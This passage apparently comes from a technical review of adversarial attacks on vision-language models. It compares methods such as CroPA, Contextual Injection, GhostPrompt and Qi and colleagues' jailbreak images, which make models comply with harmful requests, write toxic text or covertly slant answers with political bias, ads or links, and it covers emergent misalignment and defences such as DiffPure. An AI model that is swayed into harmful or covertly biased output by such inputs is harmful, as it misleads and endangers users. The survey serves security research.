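Even CroPA's perturbations rarely carried over to new pictures or models. The few successes between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP came mostly from classification requests, which produced the target output 15% of the time in one direction and 13% in the other. General questions almost never produced it.

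### Which questions the effect reaches

A later experiment separates the effect of the number of training prompts from the effect of their subject. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested Multi-P and CroPA on BLIP-2 with 200 photographs, 240 questions asking for private details, such as a name on a driving licence, and 190 harmless questions, such as whether there is a building. The target output was again "unknown". They trained on a fifth of the privacy questions and tested on all of them, so most of the test questions were new.

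Pictures trained only on privacy questions made BLIP-2 answer "unknown" to 84% of privacy questions with Multi-P and 91% with CroPA. The methods differed much more on harmless questions, where 82% of BLIP-2's answers stayed nearly unchanged with Multi-P but only 55% with CroPA. CroPA's effect therefore spread well beyond the kind of question used in training, while Multi-P's mostly did not. This is more direct evidence than the t-SNE plot that CroPA covers a wider range of prompts.

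The spread to other prompts helps an attacker who wants the same reply to everything, but it is a defect for Bai and colleagues, who want pictures that protect privacy without blocking ordinary questions.

### Why some replies are easier to force

The choice of target text affects the success rate about as much as the choice of method. Luo and colleagues trained CroPA pictures on OpenFlamingo for several targets, with these results in per cent:

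| Target text | General questions | Captioning | Average over four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| metaphor | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| I am sorry | 90 | 72 | 83 |
| I need a new phone | 83 | 70 | 79 |
| unknown | 92 | 34 | 74 |
| very good | 95 | 27 | 71 |
| too late | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| not sure | 88 | 17 | 55 |
| I do not know | 70 | 4 | 49 |
| I cannot answer | 58 | 20 | 45 |

They conclude that neither meaning, frequency nor length explains the differences between targets. "Metaphor" is much easier to force than "not sure", even though "not sure" is the more sensible answer to a question about a picture. "Very good" also does worse than "metaphor", despite being a common phrase. "I need a new phone" comes third, although it is the longest target in the table.

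Still, the three targets with the lowest averages are all ways of declining to answer. One possible reason is that there are many ways to say that one doesn't know, and the exact-match rule would count "I don't know" as a failure when the target is "I do not know". "Metaphor" has no such close variants. This guess doesn't explain why "unknown" does so much better than "not sure".

### Repeating the experiments

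Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments on OpenFlamingo in *Revisiting CroPA*. CroPA's average success rate was 77% for the target "unknown", 87% for "metaphor" and 50% for "not sure", close to the original 74%, 87% and 55%. CroPA did best and Single-P worst for all six targets they tried. They also confirmed that extra prompts soon stop helping Multi-P. However, they used the original code and random seeds, so the study mainly shows that the published code produces the published results.

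Some results were less consistent than in the original. "Not sure" almost never worked on caption requests (0.1%, compared with 17%). Average success rose with the number of training steps, as Luo and colleagues had found, but success on individual tasks went up and down. The code for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP crashed and needed considerable repair.

OpenFlamingo can also take example pictures along with the one the user asks about. When the researchers added two of these at test time, CroPA's average fell from 77% to 66%, and its rate on caption requests fell from 42% to 3%. In the original study, the average had fallen only from 74% to 70%. CroPA still did better than Multi-P, but its pictures seem to be affected less by changes in the question than by changes in the rest of the input.

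Luo and colleagues suggested that training a perturbation on more photographs would make it work on new ones. The repeat study found only limited support for this, even when any wrong answer counted as a success.

In the BLIP-2 settings that Mittal and colleagues list for ten training prompts, CroPA updates the prompt vectors only about ten times in a run of about 1,700 steps. It updates them once every 30 steps and stops after step 300. These updates are the only difference between CroPA and Multi-P.

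Mittal and colleagues also tried to improve the method by replacing its random starting noise with a trained perturbation. They used an image generator to make a picture of the target text, trained the perturbation so that the image encoder's output for the perturbed image resembled its output for that picture, and then continued with CroPA. They report that this raised the average success rate on BLIP-2 from 80% to 92%, with most of the gain on captions.

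The gain is probably smaller than that. In their detailed BLIP-2 results, the CroPA figures for "unknown" and "I am sorry" match their OpenFlamingo figures to the last digit, so these figures appear to have been copied from the wrong model. For the other three targets, the new starting point raised the average from 84% to 91%. For "unknown", it gave 90%, slightly above the 86% that Luo and colleagues reported for plain CroPA on BLIP-2.

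A second change adds a loss that pulls the image encoder's value vectors towards those of the generated picture. These vectors carry the content of each image patch. For the target "bomb", this raised the success rate from 84% to 97% on BLIP-2 and from 82% to 93% on OpenFlamingo. Mittal and colleagues report results for this change only on that target, and a bomb is easier to draw than most of the replies in the table above.

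### What remains of the original picture

A perturbation may also fail on a new prompt because the original picture still influences the answer, as Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*. A language model computes probabilities for the next token at every position in its input, including the positions of the visual vectors and the user's question, but normally only those from the end of the input onward are used to produce the reply. Yang and colleagues examined the earlier probabilities for a photograph of a cat with a perturbation meant to produce "dog", and found that most still favoured "cat".

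Their example replies from BLIP-2 show the same problem. One CroPA picture, made from a photograph of a horse, had the target "poison". When prompted to categorise the content, BLIP-2 generated the reply that the horse was eating the poison.

The Contextual Injection Attack therefore trains the picture on three losses. They raise the probability of "dog" at every visual position, of a sentence such as "this image shows a dog" at the text positions, and of the target in the reply. Their default weights are 36%, 24% and 40%, respectively.

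The algorithm trains without user prompts, filling the text positions with meaningless padding characters such as "@". Average success rates ranged from 82% to 89% across different characters, so the choice of character mattered little. If these results hold up, an attacker may not need any training questions, at least for short targets.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on 21 target words, using test prompts from the CroPA experiments. The average success rates were, in per cent:

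| Model | Single-P | Multi-P | CroPA | Contextual Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 37 | 47 | 68 | 84 |
| InstructBLIP | 28 | 39 | 41 | 62 |
| LLaVA | 5 | 26 | 34 | 59 |

Both halves of the added losses seem essential. With only the visual half, success on BLIP-2 was 49%, and with only the text half it was 45%, both close to Multi-P's rate. If the leftover content at the visual positions were the main obstacle, the visual half alone should have helped more.

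Mittal and colleagues got the opposite ranking when they tested both methods on BLIP-2, with 80% for CroPA and 37% for Contextual Injection. Different scoring rules could explain part of this. Mittal and colleagues required the exact target text, whereas Yang and colleagues trained for whole sentences and present "A dog in this image" as a good result for the target "dog". But a looser rule should also have raised CroPA's score, and Yang and colleagues measured only 56% for CroPA with the target "unknown" on BLIP-2, compared with the 86% that Luo and colleagues reported. Bai and colleagues' 91% on privacy questions is much closer to Luo and colleagues' figure. Yang and colleagues therefore probably ran CroPA under unfavourable conditions, and it is uncertain whether Contextual Injection is better.

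Their results for different targets are more reliable, because all four methods agree. On BLIP-2, names of common things such as "dog" and "flower" were easiest to force, followed by harmful things such as "bomb", and then words such as "sure", "sorry" and "unknown". CroPA's averages for the three groups were 82%, 68% and 53%. So the target's meaning does seem to matter, or at least whether a picture can show it. Luo and colleagues mostly tried phrases that no picture can show, so this pattern could hardly have appeared in their main comparison.

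Yang and colleagues suggest that common words do best because they are frequent in the training text. Their own results don't fit this explanation, since CroPA forced "fish" in 92% of tests but "yes" in only 47% and "no" in 55%. Plain text also worked better for objects. When they wrote before each prompt that the image showed a dog, BLIP-2 gave the target in 74% of tests, compared with 11% when they used "unknown" in the same sentence.

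### A text prompt that has to survive new pictures

The same min–max idea works when picture and text swap roles. In *GhostPrompt*, Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a string of text that, added to the end of a prompt, makes a model give a chosen reply whatever picture the user supplies. They consider the case where people share prompt templates online and others use them with their own pictures.

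During training, the attacker alters the pictures to raise the loss on the target reply and alters the text to lower it. Text is harder to adjust in small steps, so the method keeps probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position, adjusts them by gradient descent, and finally takes the most probable token at each position. Two further losses make the text more fluent and move the model's representation of it closer to those of harmless instructions.

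With "Yes" as the target and COCO photographs as test pictures, the success rate was 64% on MiniGPT-4, 60% on BLIP-2, 55% on InstructBLIP and 36% on LLaVA. The rates on ImageNet photographs were within two percentage points of these. The target "I'm sorry" did about as well, so the success can't be mainly due to models' often answering "Yes" to questions about pictures anyway.

Zeng and colleagues found that the number of training pictures had much the same effect as the number of training prompts had for CroPA. As they went from one picture to 100, success rose at first and then levelled off, so they chose 20. A comparison method that trained the text on 1,000 unaltered pictures levelled off at a much lower success rate. Perturbations of pictures may need more examples. In *Semantic Router* (2025), a perturbation for LLaVA that was confined to a frame around the picture worked on 10% of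 new pictures after training on ten, and on 95% after training on 50.

Zeng and colleagues partly attribute their lower success rates to words being discrete. The text they add is also easier to detect than a faint change to a picture. A filter that rejects improbable text cut the success rate on MiniGPT-4 to 13%. Repeating the prompt template four times before the added text brought it back up to 46%.

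## Sixty-six sentences that change behaviour far beyond their subject

The "unknown" pictures were trained with many different questions to produce exactly the reply the attacker wanted. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, used no questions and trained pictures only to make a model more likely to write 66 derogatory sentences. With such a picture, the model also complied more often with requests for disinformation and for help with violent crime, neither of which the sentences mention. This makes the picture a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. The training sentences are related to the resulting behaviour but cover a far narrower range.

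### Training without prompts

Of the 66 sentences, 21 attack one gender, 28 attack one race and 17 attack humanity as a whole. The objective is

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p(y_i \mid x+\delta)$$

where $y_i$ is one of the sentences and $p$ is the probability that the model writes it when it receives only the picture. The harmful request comes in at test time. Bailey and colleagues' safety override, by contrast, paired each training request with the start of a compliant reply.

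This objective does not require a broad change in behaviour. The probabilities of the 66 sentences can add up to at most 1, so the best possible picture would give each sentence a probability of 1/66, a loss of about 4.2 per sentence. A picture would reach that minimum if it made the model recite one of the 66 sentences at random when there was no request, and changed nothing else.

Qi and colleagues explain the broader effect by comparing the attack to prompt tuning and noting that language models can often learn a task from a few examples. In their view, the 66 sentences are examples of a "jailbroken mode", and the picture moves the model into that mode as a whole. But the main results for prompt tuning concern the tasks the prompts were trained on, so the comparison better explains how a picture can have a strong effect than why the effect would spread to other subjects.

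### Harmful requests on other subjects

The main tests used MiniGPT-4. Its language model, Vicuna, learned to decline harmful requests from conversations with ChatGPT. Qi and colleagues wrote 40 harmful requests in four categories, sampled ten replies to each and judged the replies by hand. A reply counted as a success if it contained the harmful content requested. The success rates, in per cent, were:

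| Input | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Picture, 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Picture, 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Picture, 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Picture, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Trained text, no picture | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

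Disinformation and violence are the categories that the 66 sentences don't cover. With no limit on the perturbation, MiniGPT-4's compliance with harmful requests rose by 42 percentage points for disinformation and 34 for violence. However, the model already complied with about half of these requests when the picture was unaltered, so its safety training was weak. Its replies also attacked identity groups that the 66 sentences didn't mention, including religious minorities and people with disabilities.

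The samples are small. The percentages fit 13, 9, 15 and 3 requests in the four categories, and ten replies to the same request tend to be alike. The ten-point rise for disinformation at 16/255 could be chance, though the rise with no limit is hard to dismiss.

A larger test used 1,000 prompts from an existing collection meant to provoke harmful replies. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 9% of MiniGPT-4's replies with the unaltered picture and 21% to 25% with the trained ones. Qi and colleagues cite self-harm and sexual content as evidence that the effect is broad, but replies in these categories rose very little, from none to at most nine in 1,000 for self-harm and from 18 to at most 28 for sexual content. Harassment, which is much closer to the training sentences, rose from 51 replies to between 142 and 175.

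### A hostile mode or fewer refusals

A simpler explanation is that the picture only makes refusals less likely. Vicuna learned to produce harmful text before it learned to refuse, so weakening its refusals would allow harmful text on every subject, including those missing from the corpus.

The human-graded results fit this account quite well, since the subjects in the training sentences had no clear advantage. With no limit on the perturbation, the picture eliminated 83% of the failures for disinformation and 68% for violence, compared with 71% for identity attacks and 54% for hostility to humanity.

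The toxicity benchmark results favour the idea of a hostile mode. Qi and colleagues used the 1,225 hardest prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished texts that tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective API, an automated service, scored each output on six kinds of toxicity, and an output counted as toxic if any score exceeded 0.5. The share of toxic outputs was 35% with the unaltered picture, 54% when pixel changes were limited to 16/255, 59% at 32/255, 67% at 64/255 and 66% with no limit. In that last case, identity attacks rose from 2.7% to 17.4% of outputs, while sexually explicit text rose only from 12.2% to 14.6%. The extra content resembled the 66 sentences, and there would be no obvious reason for that if the picture merely removed refusals.

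The trained text also suggests two effects. Qi and colleagues optimised 32 text tokens for the same loss, matching the 32 vectors that MiniGPT-4 makes from a picture. This took about 12 times as much computation and ended with a higher loss than even the 16/255 picture. The text produced toxic continuations about as often as that picture (55% against 54%), but it succeeded on only 24% of requests about violence, compared with 80% for the picture. Making a model more toxic evidently doesn't always make it more compliant. The tokens replaced the picture, though, so their proper baseline would be MiniGPT-4 with no picture, which the comparison leaves out.

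Harmless questions would be a better test, because a model in a hostile mode should insult a user who asks for a recipe, while one that has only stopped refusing should provide it. Qi and colleagues used only prompts that were harmful or chosen to draw out toxic text. Another useful control would be a picture trained on 66 harmless sentences. If it weakened refusals just as much, the content of the sentences would hardly matter.

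Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on a small version of LLaVA-1.5. The model refused every test prompt as text alone, but only 16% with jailbreak images. Removing one direction from its activations, a shift that images consistently cause, raised the refusal rate by 46 percentage points. Removing a random direction of the same size didn't have this effect. Repeating the intervention with Qi and colleagues' pictures would show whether the hostile content disappears when the refusals return.

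### Partial transfer between three models

Qi and colleagues also trained pictures on InstructBLIP, which uses Vicuna too, and on a LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which had more thorough safety training. They tested every picture on all three models with RealToxicityPrompts. Each cell below gives the percentage of toxic outputs for the best of four pictures, one for each of the three budgets and one without a limit.

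| Trained on | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

LLaVA's more thorough safety training gave it a much lower starting rate but didn't protect it from pictures trained on it directly. Pictures trained on the other two models had little effect on it.

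Choosing the best of four pictures makes transfer look stronger than it is. All four MiniGPT-4 pictures raised InstructBLIP's rate above 50%, so transfer from MiniGPT-4 to InstructBLIP, both Vicuna models, is well supported. But only one of the four LLaVA pictures made MiniGPT-4 more toxic, and the other three lowered its rate to about 30%. Only one LLaVA picture had a clear effect on InstructBLIP. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), a much larger study, found little or no transfer between models.

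### Continuing toxic text or overriding a refusal

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, offer a third explanation, that the picture mostly amplifies toxicity already in the text. They argue that under teacher forcing, the model already has the first five words of a derogatory sentence when it learns to predict the sixth, so the picture only has to help it continue. Training therefore rarely requires turning a neutral or polite opening into a harmful one.

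To measure the effect of the text alone, they gave models an ordinary picture and supplied the first words of the reply. The share of harmful continuations rose from almost none with the least toxic openings to about 20% with the most toxic. This only partly supports the argument, since even the most toxic openings left about four out of five continuations harmless, leaving much for the picture to change.

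Their stronger evidence comes from new pictures trained on the same 66 sentences, with a budget of 32/255. They tested these on RealToxicityPrompts, where 71% of the prompts are openly toxic, and on four sets of harmful requests, where at most 4% are. Two language models judged the replies. Llama Guard 3 classed each reply as safe or unsafe, while GPT-4o scored each one, and only its worst possible score counted as harmful. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful replies with an ordinary picture, then with a trained one.

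| Test set | InstructBLIP, Llama Guard | InstructBLIP, GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5, Llama Guard | LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 62.1 / 77.9 | 14.3 / 48.3 | 16.9 / 25.5 | 9.2 / 15.9 |
| HarmBench | 56.3 / 73.7 | 22.2 / 39.3 | 39.2 / 48.0 | 22.3 / 28.3 |
| JailbreakBench | 63.0 / 70.3 | 15.0 / 40.0 | 34.3 / 41.7 | 16.0 / 25.3 |
| StrongREJECT | 75.2 / 83.0 | 34.7 / 43.9 | 22.2 / 30.1 | 12.0 / 20.8 |
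| RealToxicityPrompts | 23.0 / 34.3 | 24.0 / 43.6 | 12.9 / 35.5 | 27.9 / 53.4 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that such pictures are good at making a model continue toxic text but rarely overcome its refusal of a plainly worded request. The LLaVA-1.5 results fit this conclusion, with gains of six to nine percentage points on the four sets of requests and more than 22 on RealToxicityPrompts. But with InstructBLIP, the picture raised the rate of harmful replies on AdvBench by 34 points as judged by GPT-4o, more than on RealToxicityPrompts. So how broadly the pictures work seems to depend on the model as well as on the wording of the prompt.

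### Replies that miss the question

A toxic reply may not answer the request. Zhang and colleagues, who made the self-interpreting images, describe the responses that jailbreak images produce as implausible and out of context. An attacker who only wants harmful text may not mind, but a toxicity score doesn't show whether a model is obeying a harmful request or producing insults whatever the user asks or shows it. Qi and colleagues' human grading is less affected by this problem because it required responses to contain the requested content.

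The distinction may help to explain a failure on a newer model. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, ran Qi and colleagues' method on Qwen2-VL as a baseline. A reply counted as a success only if it did what was requested. Even on the model used for training, the picture lowered the success rate from 18.4% to 1.0% on one set of harmful requests and from 26.2% to 5.4% on another. On AdvBench, the rate stayed at 0.4%.

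A picture that only made refusals less likely shouldn't lower compliance. It may have made Qwen2-VL write hostile text unrelated to the request, but Cui and colleagues don't explain the drop. It's also unclear what training data they used, because they write that they used the derogatory corpus, and then that all methods used a small set of harmful requests. They ran the method only for comparison, so they may not have tuned it for the new model.

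The Qwen2-VL picture did no better on most other models. Average success across five open VLMs barely changed on two of the three test sets and fell from 35% to 28% on the third. Success rose in some cases, such as from 14% to 29% on Qwen2.5-VL for one set. The rate stayed at 24% on GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Narrow data in other kinds of training

Research on "emergent misalignment" makes it more plausible that a narrow corpus can have a broad effect. It shows that a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful example can start to misbehave on other subjects. In most of this work, the training changes the model's weights. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) retrained Gemma3-4B, a small VLM, on harmful data from a narrow domain and found misbehaviour across unrelated tasks. The misalignment score was 71 in tests with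 pictures and 41 in tests with text alone. The effect was substantial even when only 10% of the training data was replaced with harmful examples.

The effect may still weaken as requests become less like the training data. In the moderation results for MiniGPT-4, harassment rose far more than sexual content, which would fit a gradual decline better than a switch to a single jailbroken mode.

Examples placed in the prompt are a closer parallel to a trained picture, because neither changes the model's weights. According to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), narrow harmful examples lead to broad misbehaviour only in some models, and only when the prompt presents them as behaviour to continue rather than as material to consult. Qi and colleagues' objective is similar to presenting the 66 sentences as behaviour to continue, because it trains the picture to make the model write them itself.

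## Images that slant answers while staying on the subject

A user who asks about a holiday photograph and gets abuse in reply will notice that something is wrong, so an attacker who wants to mislead people needs answers that still make sense. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang and colleagues trained pictures to give a model's answers a chosen property, such as a cheerful tone, a political slant or an added web link, while keeping those answers relevant to the question and the picture. They call the hidden effect a meta-instruction because it governs how the model answers every question about the picture.

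One example is a chart of a share price that drops sharply at the end. When asked how the drop could affect investors, LLaVA normally answered that it could damage their confidence. A perturbation trained for a positive tone made LLaVA describe the drop as a chance to buy at a lower price. Another perturbation made it suggest that Bitconnect, a cryptocurrency, might cope better with such problems.

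### Answers written for each picture

Zhang and colleagues made separate training data for each of 15 photographs, ten from COCO and five from ImageNet. GPT-4 wrote 100 questions about the main object in each photograph, then answered them all in the required way, for example in Spanish or with a Republican bias. If fewer than 80% of the answers passed an automatic check for the property, GPT-4 wrote them again. The researchers used 40 of the questions and their answers for training and the other 60 questions for testing.

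An attack succeeds if the answer $y$ meets two conditions:

$$\alpha(y, z) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \beta(c, x, y) = 1$$

The function $\alpha$ is 1 if the answer has the chosen property $z$, and $\beta$ is 1 if the answer is an appropriate response to question $c$ about picture $x$. The training objective is the standard one and includes neither function. Its targets are answers from GPT-4 that have the property and discuss the picture, so both conditions still affect training.

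Training ran for 2,000 steps with eight questions per step, so each of the 40 questions came up about 400 times. The perturbation budget was 32/255, eight times the smallest at which Bailey and colleagues' attack forced a constant reply. The test questions were new, but GPT-4 had written them in the same way and about the same object, so they probably resembled the training questions more than a real user's would.

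### How often the property appeared

Each cell below gives the percentage of answers with the property for the unaltered picture, the unaltered picture with a written instruction, and the trained picture without an instruction, in that order.

| Property | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18 / 61 / 44 | 13 / 68 / 41 | 11 / 36 / 43 |
| Negative tone | 16 / 16 / 33 | 3 / 25 / 5 | 26 / 2 / 18 |
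| Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80 | 0 / 1 / 21 | 0 / 1 / 37 |
| Informal style | 1 / 60 / 18 | 2 / 2 / 36 | 7 / 99 / 21 |
| Republican slant | 0 / 22 / 45 | 0 / 27 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 27 |
| Advertisement | 0 / 36 / 51 | 0 / 9 / 33 | 0 / 1 / 49 |
| Web link | 0 / 11 / 22 | 0 / 9 / 25 | 0 / 1 / 31 |

Zhang and colleagues tested twelve properties, but the models mostly produce three of them (English, a formal style and a neutral tone) anyway. For the other nine, the trained picture did better than the written instruction in 20 of 27 comparisons. It had almost no effect on negative tone in LLaVA, and InstructBLIP's answers were negative less often with the trained picture than with the unaltered one.

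The advertisement and the link succeeded less often than one might expect, given that every training answer for them ended with the same sentence. Bailey and colleagues' constant reply worked far more often with a much smaller budget. One likely reason is that the advertisement and the link require the model to answer the question in its own words, then add the sentence where it would normally stop.

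Tone scoring is fairly lenient. A classifier trained on tweets labels each answer positive, negative or neutral, so a cheerful remark can be enough to earn a positive label. In one example, LLaVA gave an ordinary definition of a meta-instruction and added that it was a brilliant way to improve a model. The added remark gives the answer a positive tone but doesn't change the definition.

### Did the answers stay relevant?

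To check the second condition, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether each answer was relevant to the object in the picture and answered the question. About 96% of answers passed. Even if every irrelevant answer had the chosen property, the share that met both conditions would be only about four percentage points below the figures in the table, or at least 76% for Spanish on MiniGPT-4. High relevance means little where the attack mostly failed, because ordinary answers are relevant too.

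For comparison, they trained images on fixed harmful text, using Qi and colleagues' method with the same budget. None of the answers from any of the three models was relevant. For example, when asked about the main focus of a paper, LLaVA replied that it was the opinion that humans are a plague on the earth.

The questions were harmless, so the irrelevant replies support the idea that such pictures put a model in a hostile mode and don't just weaken its refusals. But a rate of exactly zero is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' own remark that these pictures sometimes produce normal answers.

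In another example, a user asked what the colour of a red apple represented. LLaVA answered that it stood for the redistribution of wealth when the image had the perturbation for a Democratic bias, and for the blood of Americans who had died for freedom when it had the one for a Republican bias. Both replies answer the question and mention the apple, but many users would suspect that something was wrong.

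The image encoder's output also changed more than one would expect from the answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the encoder's vectors for different pictures, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. On MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was 0.69 between a photograph and slightly edited copies of it (compressed or flipped, for example), 0.58 between a photograph and its trained version, and 0.54 between unrelated photographs. On InstructBLIP, too, the similarity for trained versions was closer to that for unrelated photographs than to that for edited copies. Despite this large shift, the vectors evidently kept enough information about the object for the model to discuss it.

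### Can pictures unlock what instructions can't?

LLaVA followed a written instruction to answer in Spanish 1% of the time, while a picture trained to have the same effect worked 21% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pictures can "unlock" outputs that the model never produces in response to text. They suggest that training LLaVA to describe pictures suppressed some of the language model's ability to follow instructions, and that the perturbation restores it by acting as a soft prompt.

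They also argue that Prompt Matching can't do this, because it copies the model's responses to a written prompt. GPT-4's answers don't have this limit, since they don't depend on how LLaVA responds to instructions.

The argument about training targets is reasonable, but the claim that no text would work goes well beyond the evidence. Zhang and colleagues tried only one wording for each property, on models that follow instructions poorly. When they instructed InstructBLIP to answer formally, the share of formal answers fell from 94% to 13%. Its 99% success rate for informal answers therefore does not show that it understood the instruction, and its failures are weak evidence that other wordings would fail too.

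The results of this comparison also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version, *Soft Prompts Go Hard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used nearly the same instructions and the same number of training questions per picture, but only five photographs. For an informal style on MiniGPT-4, the instruction scored 8% and the trained picture 28% in the earlier version, compared with 60% and 18% in the later one. For a negative tone on LLaVA, the trained picture's score fell from 47% to 5%. Differences this large suggest that the results depend heavily on the choice of photographs and questions.

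Better evidence supports the idea that LLaVA's language model has abilities it tends not to use with pictures. In *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?*, Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues (2024) asked questions in fourteen languages, with either a picture or a written description in its place. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 answered in the language of the question 11 to 19 percentage points less often with the picture than with the description, depending on the test set.

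They traced the problem to the language model and partly corrected it with a steering vector, computed from one sentence in the desired language and the same sentence in English. On the 13-billion-weight model, the vector reduced the average loss from about 18 points to 10. A perturbation could plausibly have a similar effect. But the study also suggests asking the question in Spanish, an obvious text prompt that Zhang and colleagues didn't try.

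Research on soft prompts gives the claim some theoretical support. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that trained input vectors can steer a network very effectively, and can put it into internal states that ordinary tokens don't produce. A picture may well do the same. Trained inputs can't remove every limit set by the original training, however. For example, a network trained to predict tosses of coins with any bias could not be tuned to predict optimally when only two kinds of coin were possible. It is unknown whether LLaVA needs a state that text can't produce in order to write Spanish. MiniGPT-4 clearly doesn't, since it followed the written instruction 79% of the time.

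### Training on wanted and unwanted answers

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*, used even more specific data. Each training question came with two complete answers, one showing the slant $(y^+)$ and one showing its opposite $(y^-)$. For questions about pictures, a model without safety training wrote the answers. The loss for each question is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x+\delta, c)}{p(y^+ \mid x, c)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y^- \mid x+\delta, c)}{p(y^- \mid x, c)}\right)$$

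where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant (unrelated to the relevance condition). The loss falls when the perturbation makes the slanted answer more probable, or the opposite answer less probable, than with the unaltered picture.

One test measured whether models could be made to criticise a city in a photograph. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for how critical and detailed they were. LLaVA averaged 1.06 with the unaltered photograph and 1.02 with a system prompt asking for criticism. It averaged 1.74 with a picture trained by Bailey and colleagues' method and 4.00 with Lan and colleagues' picture, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. At 8/255, Lan and colleagues' picture averaged only 2.22.

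Llama 3.2, a newer model, was swayed more by text when it had to choose between a critical and a favourable answer about a portrait. It chose the critical one 83% of the time with the system prompt and 50% with the trained picture. When the model wrote its own answers, the picture scored higher, at 3.13 against 1.86. Whether text or the picture works better therefore depends on the model and the form of the test.

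Lan and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that a model's ability to follow instructions limits Prompt Matching. But on LLaVA, images trained with Bailey and colleagues' method were rated higher than the system prompt for five of the six subjects. If those images copied the system prompt's instruction, the limit can't be strict.

Neither group shows that training data this specific are necessary. Lan and colleagues changed both the data and the loss when they improved on the earlier method, and Zhang and colleagues never trained on generic questions. A property such as being written in Spanish affects almost every answer, so training on Alpaca's instructions with Spanish answers might be enough to force it. Keeping the answers faithful to the picture could be harder, because answering those instructions seldom requires the picture.

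### Smaller changes and simple defences

The effect was weaker when the pictures could be altered less. On MiniGPT-4, the trained pictures produced a positive tone in 44% of answers when each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, but only 26% when the limit was 16/255. The figure for unaltered pictures was 18%. Zhang and colleagues also tried limiting the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value. With the loosest such limit, 83% of answers had a positive tone.

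They then tested three ways of cleaning the pictures. DiffPure removes perturbations with a diffusion model, and the other two are JPEG compression and added noise. The percentages of MiniGPT-4's answers with the intended tone were:

| Picture and defence | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 18 | 16 |
| Trained picture, no defence | 44 | 33 |
| Trained picture, JPEG | 23 | 10 |
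| Trained picture, noise | 66 | 32 |
| Trained picture, DiffPure | 23 | 11 |
| Moving patch, no defence | 54 | 33 |
| Moving patch, JPEG | 52 | 26 |
| Moving patch, DiffPure | 25 | 18 |

Zhang and colleagues write that all three defences block the original attack, but their figures support this only for JPEG compression and DiffPure. The positive images were more effective with added noise than with no defence, unless the figure is a misprint. A visible moving patch, borrowed from Bailey and colleagues, withstood compression but not DiffPure.

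A defender could also try to detect the pictures instead of cleaning them, by making edited copies of an incoming picture and measuring how similar the encoder's vectors are for the picture and its copies. For MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was clearly higher for unaltered pictures (0.86) than for trained ones (0.61). For LLaVA, the averages were 0.45 and 0.40 and the ranges overlapped, so the check would often fail. An attacker who knew about the check could also train the picture to keep the similarity high.

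### New models and new pictures

Zhang and colleagues took the pictures they had trained on one version of MiniGPT-4 and tested them on five other models. Each pair of numbers below gives the percentage of answers with the intended tone, first for unaltered pictures and then for trained ones.

| Tested on | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, smaller Vicuna | 15 / 32 | 12 / 43 | 73 / 86 |
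| MiniGPT-4, Llama 2 | 26 / 44 | 5 / 35 | 69 / 86 |
| LLaVA | 13 / 47 | 3 / 12 | 84 / 59 |
| InstructBLIP | 11 / 31 | 26 / 42 | 63 / 88 |
| GPT-4o | 28 / 23 | 5 / 6 | 67 / 83 |

The effect carried over to all four open models, at least for positive and negative tone. On GPT-4o, positive answers became slightly less common and negative ones hardly changed. Only neutral answers increased, and GPT-4o usually gives those anyway.

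The figures for the open models are probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues saved ten versions of each perturbation from different stages of training and reported the most successful. This may explain why pictures trained on MiniGPT-4 made 42% of InstructBLIP's answers negative in tone, while pictures trained on InstructBLIP itself did so in only 18%.

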